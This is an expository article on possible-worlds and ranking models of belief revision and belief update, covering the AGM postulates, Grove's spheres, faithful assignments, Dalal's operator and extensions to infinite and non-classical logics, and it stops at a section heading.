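# Possible-worlds and Kripke models of belief revision and belief update

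## Beliefs as sets of possible worlds, and two ways they change

Belief revision, or belief change, is the branch of logic that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. The agent can be a person, a robot or a database, since the theory requires only a set of sentences that the agent accepts and a new sentence from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* dates the subject to the mid-1980s and traces it to programmers' procedures for keeping databases current and philosophers' accounts of when it is rational to give up a theory.

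Logicians distinguish two ways of changing beliefs. Revision corrects or extends an agent's beliefs about a world that has not changed, while update adjusts them to fit a world that has. The two can give different results from the same starting beliefs and the same new sentence, and most models in the field exist to explain how.

Logic alone does not determine the result of either operation. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one entry has to go, and logic does not determine which. Even someone who drops the first entry has a further choice, because they could keep a weaker version of it, such as "all European swans except this one are white".

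### Worlds and belief sets

A propositional language consists of atomic sentences and the compound sentences built from them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). A possible world is an assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence, which determines the truth value of every compound sentence.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, uses an example small enough to write out in full. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, each with a light. Let a be the sentence "the light in room A is on" and b the sentence "the light in room B is on". There are four worlds:

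- w1: A on, B off
- w2: both on
- w3: both off
- w4: A off, B on

With n atomic sentences there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, so thirty atomic sentences give more than a billion. Possible-worlds models are therefore rarely a practical way to compute a change of belief, though they specify what the change should produce. Gärdenfors thinks sets of sentences are much easier to handle on a computer.

For any sentence φ, [φ] is the set of worlds where φ is true. Here [b] is {w2, w4}. A sentence ψ is a logical consequence of a set of sentences X if ψ is true in every world where all the sentences in X are true, and Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). This is a large idealization, since no one believes everything that follows from what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,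 the philosopher Isaac Levi responds by reading K as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has ever thought of them.

A belief set is consistent if all its sentences are true in at least one world. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every sentence, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language.

[K] is the set of worlds where everything in K is true, which are the worlds the agent has not ruled out. Bonanno's agent initially believes that the lights match (a ↔ b) and has no other information, so [K] = {w2, w3}. The agent believes "if A's light is on, so is B's", because that holds in both worlds. It believes neither a nor ¬a, because A's light is on in one of these worlds and off in the other. The real world need not be in [K]. Bonanno places the agent in w1, where the lights do not match, so the agent's belief is false.

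With finitely many atoms, belief sets correspond one to one with sets of worlds. The belief set for a given set of worlds consists of the sentences true in all of them, so the fewer worlds an agent considers possible, the more it believes. An agent who has ruled out nothing considers all four worlds possible and believes only tautologies. If it rules out w1 and w4, it believes that the lights match. If it also rules out w3, it believes a, b and everything that follows from them. If it rules out every world, [K] is empty and the agent "believes" every sentence, which is the inconsistent case again.

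The simplest change is expansion, K + φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). The agent adds φ, draws the consequences and removes nothing. In terms of worlds, [K + φ] is the intersection of [K] and [φ]. Expanding "the lights match" by b leaves only w2. Expansion works well unless the agent already believes ¬φ. In that case, [K] and [φ] have no world in common, and the result is the inconsistent belief set. The swan database is in this position, so it needs an operation that can also remove beliefs.

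### The eight AGM postulates

The standard account of that operation is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), who presented it in *On the logic of theory change*. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field's history, still call it the dominant approach. It lists conditions that any rational revision K ∗ φ should meet, rather than giving a single formula for revision. The guiding idea is that information is valuable, so an agent should give up no more of it than the input requires. The conditions below have their usual names.

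- (K∗1) Closure: K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ). The outcome is again a belief set.
- (K∗2) Success: φ ∈ K ∗ φ. The agent comes to believe the input.
- (K∗3) Inclusion: K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ. The agent gains nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the input imply together.
- (K∗4) Vacuity: if ¬φ ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ φ. An agent who did not disbelieve the input keeps every old belief.
- (K∗5) Consistency: K ∗ φ is inconsistent if and only if φ is a contradiction.
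- (K∗6) Extensionality: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ. The wording of the input makes no difference.
- (K∗7) Superexpansion: K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ. Revising by a conjunction yields nothing that the agent could not get by revising by φ and then simply adding ψ.
- (K∗8) Subexpansion: if ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ). The reverse also holds, provided that ψ is compatible with the agent's beliefs after the revision by φ.

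Three of these are easier to understand as statements about worlds. (K∗2) becomes [K ∗ φ] ⊆ [φ], so only φ-worlds remain open after the revision. (K∗3) becomes [K] ∩ [φ] ⊆ [K ∗ φ], so a world that was open before and fits the input must stay open. The inclusion is reversed from the version for belief sets because fewer worlds mean more beliefs. (K∗4) becomes the condition that if [K] and [φ] overlap, then [K ∗ φ] ⊆ [K], so no world that the agent had ruled out comes back in.

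Together, the three imply that whenever the input is compatible with the old beliefs, [K ∗ φ] is [K] ∩ [φ], so revision is the same as expansion.

(K∗7) and (K∗8) apply the same idea to K ∗ φ instead of K. Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that (K∗3) and (K∗4) are the special case in which φ is a tautology, since revising by a tautology leaves K unchanged.

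When the input contradicts the old beliefs, the postulates allow many different responses. Suppose the agent who thinks the lights match hears that they do not. The input is true in w1 and w4, both of which the agent had ruled out. The agent may now settle on w1, settle on w4, or leave both open, and each answer is compatible with all eight postulates. An agent could even respond to every contradicting input by giving up all its old beliefs and believing only φ and its consequences. That policy also satisfies the postulates, though Gärdenfors thinks it discards far too much. He objects equally to the opposite extreme, in which any contradicting input leaves the agent with a single world and so with an opinion on every question. He accepts that the postulates do not determine which policy to use, because he thinks it is a mistake to expect logic alone to do so.

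(K∗2) attracts the most criticism. It requires the agent to believe whatever it is told, but one can imagine claims so outlandish that no report should make anyone accept them. Camargo's general answer to such examples is that the postulates describe rational revision, so a real case that violates them is a case of irrationality. This answer is consistent, but if no example can count against the postulates, then examples cannot support them either. The case for them then has to rest on the principle of minimal change or on models that make the postulates look natural.

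A limit that matters more for what follows is that every postulate compares changes to the same K under different inputs, and none compares K with another belief set K′. If one agent believes that both lights are on, another believes that both are off, and each is told that exactly one is on, nothing in (K∗1) to (K∗8) connects their revised beliefs. The first may conclude that it is A's light and the second that it is B's, or the reverse, or either may suspend judgement. Bonanno makes this restriction to a single K explicit by defining a revision function as a function of the input alone, with K held fixed.

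The postulates leave the same gap when one agent revises its beliefs twice. If the second input ψ is compatible with K ∗ φ, they determine the result, because revising K ∗ φ by ψ is then expansion and gives K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ). If ψ contradicts K ∗ φ, they allow the agent to revise its new belief set in a way unrelated to how it revised the old one. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) therefore presents the eight as postulates for "one-shot" revision, and adds four more that Darwiche and Pearl proposed in 1997 for revisions in sequence.

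### A photograph and a robot

Bonanno's example, which has two endings, involves two rooms, each with a light on a motion-activated switch. Once on, a light stays on until somebody turns it off by hand. There is no passage between the rooms. The agent believes that the lights are either both on or both off.

In the first ending, the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room. It receives a photograph from a camera in room B showing that the light there is on, so the input is b. Since b is compatible with K, the postulates require the result to be [K] ∩ [b] = {w2, w3} ∩ {w2, w4} = {w2}. The agent now believes that both lights are on. This is correct because the lights matched, nothing has happened since, and B's light is on.

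In the second ending there is no photograph, and the agent instead watches a robot roll into room B. The robot cannot switch a light off, but its movement turns on B's light if it is not already on. The input is again b, since the agent can now be sure that B's light is on, but this time it should not conclude anything about A. In one of the two open worlds, both lights were on, so the robot changed nothing and the world is still w2. In the other, both were off, so the robot turned on only B's light and the world is now w4. The agent cannot tell which of these happened, so it is left with {w2, w4}, believing b and having no view about a.

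| World | Light A | Light B | Open at first | Open after the photograph | Open after the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | on | off | no | no | no |
| w2 | on | on | yes | yes | yes |
| w3 | off | off | yes | no | no |
| w4 | off | on | no | no | yes |

The photograph eliminates worlds, whereas the robot's visit changes w3 into w4, a world the agent had earlier excluded. This directly violates (K∗4). Because the agent did not disbelieve b, (K∗4) requires it to keep every old belief, including the belief that the lights match, but it loses that belief after the robot's visit. The agent makes no mistake in giving it up, since the belief was about the lights before the robot went in and may well have been true.

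The agent learns the sentence b in both endings but in different ways, and the formal language cannot record the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case with the same structure, in which someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. She can rule out the magazine if she hears that it is a book, but she should conclude nothing about the magazine if she hears that somebody has since put a book there.

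Database researchers noticed the difference in the same year that the AGM paper appeared. In *On the Use of an Extended Relational Model to Handle Changing Incomplete Information*, Keller and Wilkins (1985) studied databases with missing entries and distinguished modelling incompletely known worlds from modelling changes in those worlds. Wilkins later published as Marianne Winslett, and most of the literature cites this work under that name. Winslett (1986) is a doctoral dissertation on incomplete information. The AGM paper, by contrast, is about eliminating a proposition from a theory or introducing one into it, and Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes.

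The two lines of research met in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (Katsuno and Mendelzon 1991). By then, much research on knowledge bases treated the AGM postulates as rules for any adequate operator. In the book version of the paper, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) argue that "no such set of postulates will be adequate for every application". They define revision as incorporating new information about a static world, and update as bringing a knowledge base up to date when the world it describes changes. One of their examples of update is the instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%". If the database allows that Joe earns either 40,000 or 50,000, it should afterwards allow 42,000 or 52,500. The update replaces both old possibilities, but not because either was a mistake. Katsuno and Mendelzon concluded that the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they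 can describe update, and they wrote a separate set for it, the KM postulates.

Most authors still follow Katsuno and Mendelzon in using revision for new information about a static world and update for information about a changing one. Some, including Bonanno, doubt that "static" and "changing" are more than an interpretation added to the formal theory.

### Rankings and representation theorems

A set of worlds represents what an agent believes, but not how the agent would respond to a surprise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe holds these as two separate opinions. Bob's basic beliefs are p and the claim that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party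 will not support it. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy, while Bob concludes that she will not. They began with the same belief set and the same single open world, so the model needs something beyond [K] to distinguish them.

Most models add a ranking of worlds. For example, Abe ranks the world where p is false and q true ahead of the world where both are false, and Bob ranks them the other way round. Such a ranking is called a preorder, which is a relation ≤ between worlds that is reflexive (w ≤ w for every w) and transitive (if u ≤ v and v ≤ w, then u ≤ w). World u is strictly ahead of v if u ≤ v holds and v ≤ u does not. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) defines the minimal worlds of a set as those that no other member of the set is strictly ahead of. Depending on the model, "ahead" can mean more plausible, closer to what the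 agent believes, or closer to some particular world.

Preorders allow ties. A total preorder compares any two worlds, while a partial one may leave some pairs incomparable. For example, suppose we rank all four worlds by their closeness to w2, where both lights are on. One method counts the lights that differ. It puts w2 first, w1 and w4 tied with one difference each, and w3 last, so the ranking is total. Another method puts u ahead of v only if the lights that differ in u are a proper subset of those that differ in v. This makes w1 and w4 incomparable rather than tied, because A's light differs in one and B's in the other. With two lights, both methods pick out the same minimal worlds from any set, but with a third light, in room C, they can disagree. Suppose only A's light differs in one world, while both B's and C's differ in another. Counting puts the first world ahead, but the second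 method cannot compare them. If these are the only two candidates, both are minimal under the second method, and the agent has to treat both as possible.

A representation theorem connects the rankings used to construct changes of belief with the postulates used to judge them. It states that the operators satisfying a given set of postulates are exactly those that a given kind of model generates. One half of the proof shows that every operator built from such a model satisfies the postulates. The other half, usually the harder, shows that every operator satisfying the postulates can be built from some model of that kind. Alchourrón and colleagues proved theorems of this sort in 1985 for a construction that works on sentences. To revise K by φ, the construction takes the largest parts of K that do not imply ¬φ, selects the best of them, keeps what the selected parts have in common, and then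 adds φ.

The version for worlds is short enough to check by hand. Suppose the agent responds to φ by choosing a set of φ-worlds that (i) is non-empty if any φ-world exists and (ii) equals [K] ∩ [φ] whenever that intersection is non-empty. The operators that follow this rule are exactly those that satisfy (K∗1) to (K∗6). An operator that follows the rule satisfies (K∗1) because the sentences true throughout a set of worlds always form a belief set. Choosing only φ-worlds gives (K∗2), condition (ii) gives (K∗3) and (K∗4), and condition (i) gives (K∗5). (K∗6) holds because the choice depends on [φ], not on the wording of φ. Conversely, if an operator satisfies all six postulates, the sets [K ∗ φ] follow the rule.

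A theorem like this shows what accepting the postulates amounts to, not that they are right. This one also reveals a gap, because the rule does not require the agent's choices for different inputs to cohere. Suppose an agent believes that both lights are on. Told that they are not both on, it concludes that A's is on and B's is off, which is w1. Told instead that B's is off, it concludes that both are off, which is w3. Each answer obeys the rule, but together they make little sense, because the agent preferred w1 when w1, w3 and w4 were all available but chose w3 when only w1 and w3 were. (K∗7) excludes this combination. So does any single ranking of worlds from which the agent always takes the minimal ones: if w1 alone is minimal among the three, it ranks strictly ahead of w3, whether or not w4 is available.

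## Revision with one ranking of worlds: Grove, and Katsuno and Mendelzon

An agent that uses a single ranking of worlds makes choices that are coherent in the way required by (K∗7) and (K∗8). Conversely, every operator that satisfies all eight postulates comes from such a ranking. Grove proved this in *Two modellings for theory change* (1988), using an idea from David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis pictured the worlds most similar to the actual one in a small sphere around it, with less similar worlds in larger spheres. Grove replaced the actual world at the centre with the agent's beliefs.

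### Spheres around a belief set

Fix a belief set K. A system of spheres around K is a collection of sets of worlds that meets four conditions, which Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, list as follows:

- (S1) Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
- (S2) [K] is the smallest sphere.
- (S3) The set of all worlds is the largest sphere.
- (S4) If any sphere contains a φ-world, then there is a smallest sphere that contains one.

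To revise K by φ, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a φ-world and keeps the φ-worlds in that sphere. If c(φ) is this sphere, then [K ∗ φ] = [φ] ∩ c(φ). If φ is compatible with K, then c(φ) is [K] and the revision is an expansion. If φ is a contradiction, no sphere contains a φ-world and the result is the inconsistent belief set.

The agent who believes that the two lights match has [K] = {w2, w3}. Its spheres must begin with {w2, w3} and end with all four worlds. At most one sphere fits in between, either {w1, w2, w3} or {w2, w3, w4}. Suppose the agent then learns that the lights differ, which is true in w1 and w4. If there is no sphere in between, the agent leaves both worlds open. With {w1, w2, w3} in between it settles on w1, and with {w2, w3, w4} it settles on w4. These are the three responses that the postulates allow, and each comes from exactly one system of spheres.

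Grove's theorem is that, for any K, a way of revising K satisfies (K∗1) to (K∗8) if and only if some system of spheres around K produces it.

A system of spheres can be restated as a ranking of worlds, where u ≤ v if every sphere that contains v also contains u. Because the spheres are nested, any two worlds can be compared, so the ranking is a total preorder with the worlds of [K] first. Areces and Becher (2012), in *Analytic AGM Revision*, also express the ranking with numbers. Worlds in [K] get the lowest number, those in the next ring get a higher one, and so on outwards. The number serves as a distance from K, and revision selects the φ-worlds at the smallest distance.

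### Faithful assignments and the postulates (R1) to (R6)

Katsuno and Mendelzon worked out the ranking version in 1991, in a separate paper from the one on update. They assumed a finite language, where a single sentence, called a belief base, can express everything an agent believes. One can be built by describing each world in [K] with a conjunction and joining the conjunctions with "or". Revising a belief base κ by φ gives another sentence, κ ∗ φ. In this setting, the eight AGM postulates reduce to six.

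- (R1) κ ∗ φ implies φ.
- (R2) If κ ∧ φ is consistent, then κ ∗ φ is equivalent to κ ∧ φ.
- (R3) If φ is consistent, then so is κ ∗ φ.
- (R4) If κ is equivalent to κ′ and φ to φ′, then κ ∗ φ is equivalent to κ′ ∗ φ′.
- (R5) (κ ∗ φ) ∧ ψ implies κ ∗ (φ ∧ ψ).
- (R6) If (κ ∗ φ) ∧ ψ is consistent, then κ ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) implies (κ ∗ φ) ∧ ψ.

(R1) is Success, (R2) combines Inclusion and Vacuity, (R3) is Consistency, and (R4) is Extensionality, extended to cover different wordings of the old beliefs. (R5) and (R6) correspond to (K∗7) and (K∗8). Closure needs no counterpart because a single sentence already represents all its consequences.

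A faithful assignment gives every belief base κ a total preorder ≤κ on worlds, subject to three conditions:

1. Any two κ-worlds tie.
2. Every κ-world is strictly ahead of every world where κ is false.
3. Equivalent belief bases get the same preorder.

By the representation theorem, an operator satisfies (R1) to (R6) if and only if there is a faithful assignment such that, for every κ and φ, [κ ∗ φ] is the set of minimal φ-worlds under ≤κ.

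Each belief base has one preorder, and the conditions, like the AGM postulates, do not connect belief bases that are not equivalent. Areces and Becher, drawing on a communication from Makinson, make this precise by showing that if a function copies one AGM revision function for some belief sets and another for the rest, it is also an AGM revision function. The theorem also does not specify which preorder an agent should adopt after a revision. Models with changing rankings address that question.

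Totality is also a strong demand, since the agent must rank every pair of worlds or count them as tied. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved a second theorem for partial preorders, with weaker conditions in place of (R6). Lindström and Rabinowicz moved further from Grove by treating revision as a relation, so that the same beliefs and input can have several equally reasonable outcomes.

### Why the theorem holds

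An agent that uses a faithful assignment and always keeps the minimal φ-worlds satisfies (R1) to (R4). (R1) holds because every world the agent keeps is a φ-world. (R2) holds because, if some κ-world satisfies φ, the first two conditions on faithful assignments make the κ-worlds in [φ] the minimal φ-worlds. (R3) holds because a finite non-empty set of worlds always has a minimal member, and (R4) follows from the third condition.

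The remaining postulates, (R5) and (R6), are trivially true unless some minimal φ-world also satisfies ψ. Let u be such a world. No φ-world is strictly preferred to u, so no (φ ∧ ψ)-world is either. Hence u is a minimal (φ ∧ ψ)-world, which proves (R5). For (R6), let v be any minimal (φ ∧ ψ)-world. Then v ≤ u, because u is also a (φ ∧ ψ)-world, and u ≤ x for every φ-world x, because u is a minimal φ-world. By transitivity v ≤ x, so v is a minimal φ-world too. (R3) also relies on transitivity, because in a cycle of strict preferences every world has another preferred to it, so none is minimal.

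The other half of the proof starts with an operator that satisfies the six postulates and derives a ranking from it. In a finite language, any two worlds u and v have a sentence that is true only in those two. Katsuno and Mendelzon revise κ by that sentence and set u ≤ v if the result leaves u open.

With two lights, these sentences are quite ordinary. Suppose an agent believes that both lights are on, so only w2 is open. The other three worlds form three pairs:

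- "The lights differ" is true in w1 and w4.
- "B's light is off" is true in w1 and w3.
- "A's light is off" is true in w3 and w4.

If the agent would settle on w1 in the first case, w1 in the second and w4 in the third, it ranks the worlds w2, w1, w4, w3, from nearest to farthest. These three responses determine its response to every other input.

The relation is total because (R1) and (R3) guarantee that revising by the pair leaves at least one of the two worlds. It is faithful because, by (R2), revising by the pair leaves only u if u is a κ-world and v is not.

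The proof that ≤ is transitive uses (R5) and (R6). Suppose u ≤ v and v ≤ w for distinct worlds u, v and w, and let T be the set of worlds that remain open after revising κ by a sentence true in exactly these three. T is non-empty. If T contains a member of some pair of these worlds, (R5) and (R6) together require that revising κ by a sentence true in exactly that pair leaves open exactly the members of the pair that are in T.

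- If T contains v, then u is in T as well, because u ≤ v means that u stays open when the agent revises by the pair u, v.
- If T contains w, then v is in T for the same reason, and so is u.
- If T contains neither v nor w, then u is all that is left.

So u is in T in every case. Revising by the pair u, w therefore leaves u open, which means that u ≤ w. The step from the earlier pair to T uses (R6), or (K∗8), and the step from T to the pair u, w uses (R5), or (K∗7).

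Without these two postulates, the preferences could run in a circle. For example, the agent with both lights on might prefer w1 to w4, w4 to w3, and w3 to w1. If it then hears "the lights are not both on", which leaves all three worlds as candidates, it has no acceptable response, because whichever world it keeps, it prefers one of the other two.

We still have to check that this ranking reproduces the operator. If u is open after revision by φ and v is any other φ-world, (R5) keeps u open after revision by the pair u, v, so u ≤ v and u is minimal. Conversely, suppose u is a minimal φ-world and v is a world that is open after revision by φ. Since u ≤ v, u is open after revision by the pair u, v. Because v is open after revision by φ, (R6) implies that every world open after revision by the pair is also open after revision by φ, and this includes u.

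In *Contraction in Propositional Logic*, Caridroit, Konieczny and Marquis adapt the argument to contraction, in which an agent gives up a belief without adopting a new one. To stop believing φ, the agent keeps the worlds already open and adds the nearest worlds where φ is false. With the ranking w2, w1, w4, w3, an agent that stops believing b adds w1 to w2 and still believes a.

### Dalal's operator

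The theorem guarantees that a ranking exists but does not supply one. Dalal had proposed a particular ranking in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* in 1988, the year of Grove's paper. Dalal treats a change in the truth value of one atom as the smallest possible change to a world. If the input contradicts the agent's beliefs, the procedure adds to the believed worlds every world that differs from one of them in one atom. If none of these satisfies the input, it adds the worlds that differ in two atoms, and so on until some world satisfies it. The result is the set of worlds in the widened set where the input is true.

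The successive sets form a system of spheres. Equivalently, each world's rank is its Hamming distance from the nearest believed world, meaning the number of atoms on which the two worlds differ.

For an agent who believes that both lights are on, the spheres are {w2}, then {w1, w2, w4}, then all four worlds. If it hears that the lights are not both on, it concludes that exactly one is. Dalal also computes the widened set without listing worlds. For each atom in the belief base, Dalal makes two copies of the base, one with the atom replaced by "true" and one with it replaced by "false", then joins all the copies with "or". From a ∧ b this produces a ∨ b, and adding the input leaves exactly one light on. Every widening still requires a consistency check, which is NP-complete in general.

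Dalal compares this answer with those of four earlier methods. All four return only the input, "not both on", so they keep none of the agent's old beliefs. Two of them also give a different answer if the database stores a and b separately instead of as one conjunction, so they violate (R4).

With a third light, in room C, the operator can keep more complicated beliefs. Each world is a string of three digits for a, b and c, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If the believed worlds are 000 and 011, the agent believes that A's light is off and that the lights in B and C match.

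| Atoms that differ from the nearest believed world | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |
| 2 | 101, 110 |

Suppose the input is a. The a-worlds are 100, 101, 110 and 111, and the nearest are 100 and 111. The agent changes its mind about A and still believes that B and C match. If the input is instead a ∧ ¬c, the candidates are 100 and 110. Only 100 remains, because it is one change away from 000, while 110 is two changes away from either believed world. The agent now also believes that B's light is off. This is reasonable if nothing has happened in the rooms, because C's light is off and the agent has no reason to doubt that B and C match. World 011 contributes nothing to the result, because its nearest candidate, 110, is farther from it than 100 is from 000.

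An agent that gives up all its old beliefs whenever an input contradicts them has a system of only two spheres, [K] and the set of all worlds. After the input a, the agent considers all four a-worlds possible, so it no longer believes that B and C match. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, notes that Dalal's operator also satisfies the AGM postulates and calls it more refined than this policy.

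Dalal also requires fairness, which the AGM postulates do not. If several outcomes are equally good, the operator should not pick one arbitrarily. An agent that believes the lights match and hears that they differ must therefore treat both w1 and w4 as possible. Counting atoms ensures this because it treats every atom alike.

The drawback of this even-handedness is that the count depends on which sentences are atoms. If we describe the two rooms with the atoms a and m, where m is the sentence "the lights match", the worlds are the same four as before, but some of the distances change. Both atoms are true in w2. From there, w4 is now two changes away instead of one, and w3 is one change away instead of two. An agent in w2 that hears "the lights are not both on" now keeps w1 and w3 and concludes that B's light is off. In the original language it kept w1 and w4. (R4) does not prohibit this,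 because it compares sentences within one language.

Counting also assumes that all changes are equally likely. In Dalal's application, finding faulty parts in a device, one diagnosis might be that component b is faulty, and another that c, d and e all are. Dalal's operator returns only the first, while Raymond Reiter's method for the same problem returns both. If b almost never fails and the other three share a fuse, an engineer would want to see the second diagnosis. The theorem allows a ranking with weights that reflect this, but someone has to supply the weights.

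### The limit assumption and infinite languages

Condition (S4) is called the limit assumption, a term from Lewis. In terms of rankings, it requires every consistent sentence to have nearest worlds. It always holds for a finite language, which has only finitely many worlds. With infinitely many atoms it can fail, because the worlds where a sentence is true may get closer and closer without any being nearest.

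Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, give an example with infinitely many atoms, p1, p2, p3 and so on. The agent believes p1, so worlds where p1 is true come first. Among the other worlds, those with finitely many true atoms come next, and the more true atoms a world has, the closer it is. The remaining worlds come last. This ordering is a total preorder and meets the conditions for a faithful assignment. If the agent then learns ¬p1, there are no nearest ¬p1-worlds, because for every ¬p1-world with finitely many true atoms, another with one more true atom is closer. The rule gives the empty set, and the agent's beliefs become inconsistent although the input was consistent.

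The limit assumption excludes such rankings. As Areces and Becher explain, it requires a nearest member only for sets of worlds that some sentence describes. Well-foundedness is a stronger condition that requires one for every set. Whether a ranking satisfies the limit assumption can therefore depend on the language. Falakh and colleagues take the integers as worlds and rank smaller numbers as closer. The assumption holds if every sentence has the form "the number is at least n", because n itself is nearest. It fails if every sentence has the form "the number is at most n", because no integer is the smallest.

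Infinite languages cause a second difficulty, which affected Grove's own proof. In such a language, no belief set corresponds to exactly the set of all worlds except one. A sentence mentions only finitely many atoms, so if it is false in the missing world, it is also false in many others that differ only in atoms it does not mention. The only sentences true throughout the set are therefore tautologies, which are true in the missing world too. Priest and Tanaka (1997), in *On an Error in Grove's Proof*, found that Grove wrongly assumes in verifying (K∗7) that [K ∗ φ] can never contain more worlds than [φ] ∩ c(φ), and that his verification of (K∗8) has a similar problem.

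The theorem survives, and Priest and Tanaka give two repairs. The first defines K ∗ φ as the set of sentences true at every world in [φ] ∩ c(φ). The proof then uses that set of worlds directly, without assuming that it equals [K ∗ φ]. This works in classical logic, but it can fail in logics where "A or B" and "not A" do not together imply B. The second repair requires each sphere to be the set of worlds where some single sentence is true. It is more general, and Priest and Tanaka find it plausible for a finite agent.

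Katsuno and Mendelzon's method of pairs also fails, because it needs a sentence that is true in exactly two worlds, and an infinite language has none. Peppas and Williams instead derive the ranking from Grove's spheres. They rank the models of a language, which are the structures that make its sentences true or false. This lets them include first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", in which two different models can make exactly the same sentences true. Their version of the theorem still holds, with the limit assumption as an explicit condition on the ranking.

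### Beyond propositional logic

Some languages have too few sentences for the proof, even with finitely many worlds. Horn logic, which is popular in databases because reasoning in it is fast, allows only conjunctions of rules such as "if p and q, then r". If a Horn sentence is true when only A's light is on and true when only B's is on, it is also true when both are off. So no Horn sentence means "exactly one light is on", and a reasoner limited to Horn sentences could never receive that report.

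Falakh and colleagues extend the theorem to every logic in which a sentence follows from others when it is true in all their models. They replace the test on pairs with one that uses the inputs available in the language. World u is strictly ahead of v only if revising by some input true in both leaves u open and rules out v. If no input separates them in this way, the two worlds tie. Given (R5) and (R6), the new test still compares any two worlds, but the resulting relation may not be transitive.

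Their example is a language of eleven sentences with no connectives and six worlds, numbered 0 to 5. The agent believes that it is in world 3. One sentence is true in worlds 0 and 1, another in 1 and 2, and a third in 2 and 0. The agent settles on world 0 when it learns the first, 1 when it learns the second, and 2 when it learns the third, so its preferences are circular. In propositional logic, a sentence true in exactly those three worlds would expose the conflict, as it did with the lights. This language has no such sentence, because every sentence true in all three is also true in world 4. The agent prefers world 4 to any of them, so it satisfies every postulate.

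The general theorem replaces transitivity with a weaker property called min-retractivity. A ranking has this property if, whenever u is minimal among the φ-worlds and v is a φ-world with v ≤ u, v is also minimal among them. The proof of (R6) above used transitivity for exactly this step. Falakh and colleagues show that the operators satisfying the postulates are again exactly those that come from faithful total rankings, provided the rankings are min-retractive and satisfy a limit assumption.

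Circular preferences are arguably irrational in any language, in which case the postulates should exclude them. Researchers have proposed an extra postulate that does so, and Falakh and colleagues show that it restores transitivity. They also show that any logic with "or" excludes the circles even without the extra postulate. In the example, "or" would combine the three two-world sentences into a sentence true in exactly worlds 0, 1 and 2, and the agent would have to respond to it. The circular agent therefore looks less like one with a different standard of rationality and more like an inconsistent one whose language lacks the sentence that would reveal the inconsistency.

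A ranking can also fail to produce an operator because the language cannot express the outcome. Falakh and colleagues illustrate this with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Suppose an agent believes that a string consists of "ba" repeated any number of times, and then learns that it consists of one or more a's followed by one or more b's. If the agent ranks strings by whether their letter counts match those of a believed string, the nearest candidates are those with equally many a's and b's, and no regular expression describes that set. Ranking strings by the number of edits needed to reach a believed string, much as Dalal counts atoms, avoids the problem. The full theorem therefore also requires that the set of minimal worlds always be expressible.

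Grimaldi, Martinez and Rodriguez (2026), in *An Abstract Worlds Semantic Framework for Belief Change Operators*, start from the other end and leave language out until last. Their worlds are the members of an arbitrary set, and both the agent's beliefs A and the input B are subsets of it. A basic revision of A by B must satisfy four conditions:

- The result is contained in B.
- The result contains A ∩ B.
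- The result is non-empty if B is.
- If A and B overlap, the result is exactly A ∩ B.

They construct such a revision with a function that selects additional worlds from the part of B outside A. These conditions correspond to (K∗1) to (K∗6), so the choices for different inputs need not cohere, and the construction needs no ranking.

To take account of the language of a given logic, Grimaldi and colleagues allow as beliefs only the sets of worlds that correspond to belief sets in that logic, and require revision to return another such set. In finite propositional logic every set of worlds qualifies, which gives Katsuno and Mendelzon's setting. In infinite propositional logic, the result is AGM revision if each input must be a single sentence, and "multiple change" if an input may be a set of sentences. These three frameworks, which researchers had developed separately, therefore share one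 operation and differ in the inputs and outputs they allow.

The framework also covers agents who do not fully accept what they hear. Grimaldi and colleagues imagine Clementina, who believes that her former partner does not love her. After she wins the lottery, the partner phones to profess love and say that the breakup was always a mistake. Under (K∗2), she would have to believe both claims. A more general operation, which they call versatile, requires only that the result contain A ∩ B and lie within A ∪ B. Clementina can then believe that her former partner regrets the breakup but be undecided about whether the love is real.

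## Update with a separate ranking for each world

Grove's spheres and Katsuno and Mendelzon's faithful assignments both rank worlds by their distance from the agent's beliefs as a whole. That works for the photograph of room B, but not for the robot. The agent's beliefs leave open both w2 (both lights on) and w3 (both off). Revision by b keeps only w2, because it already satisfies b. But the robot may have turned w3 into w4 (only B's light on), so the result should include w4 too. An update operator therefore takes each open world separately, finds the worlds closest to it that satisfy the input, and combines the results.

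### The possible models approach

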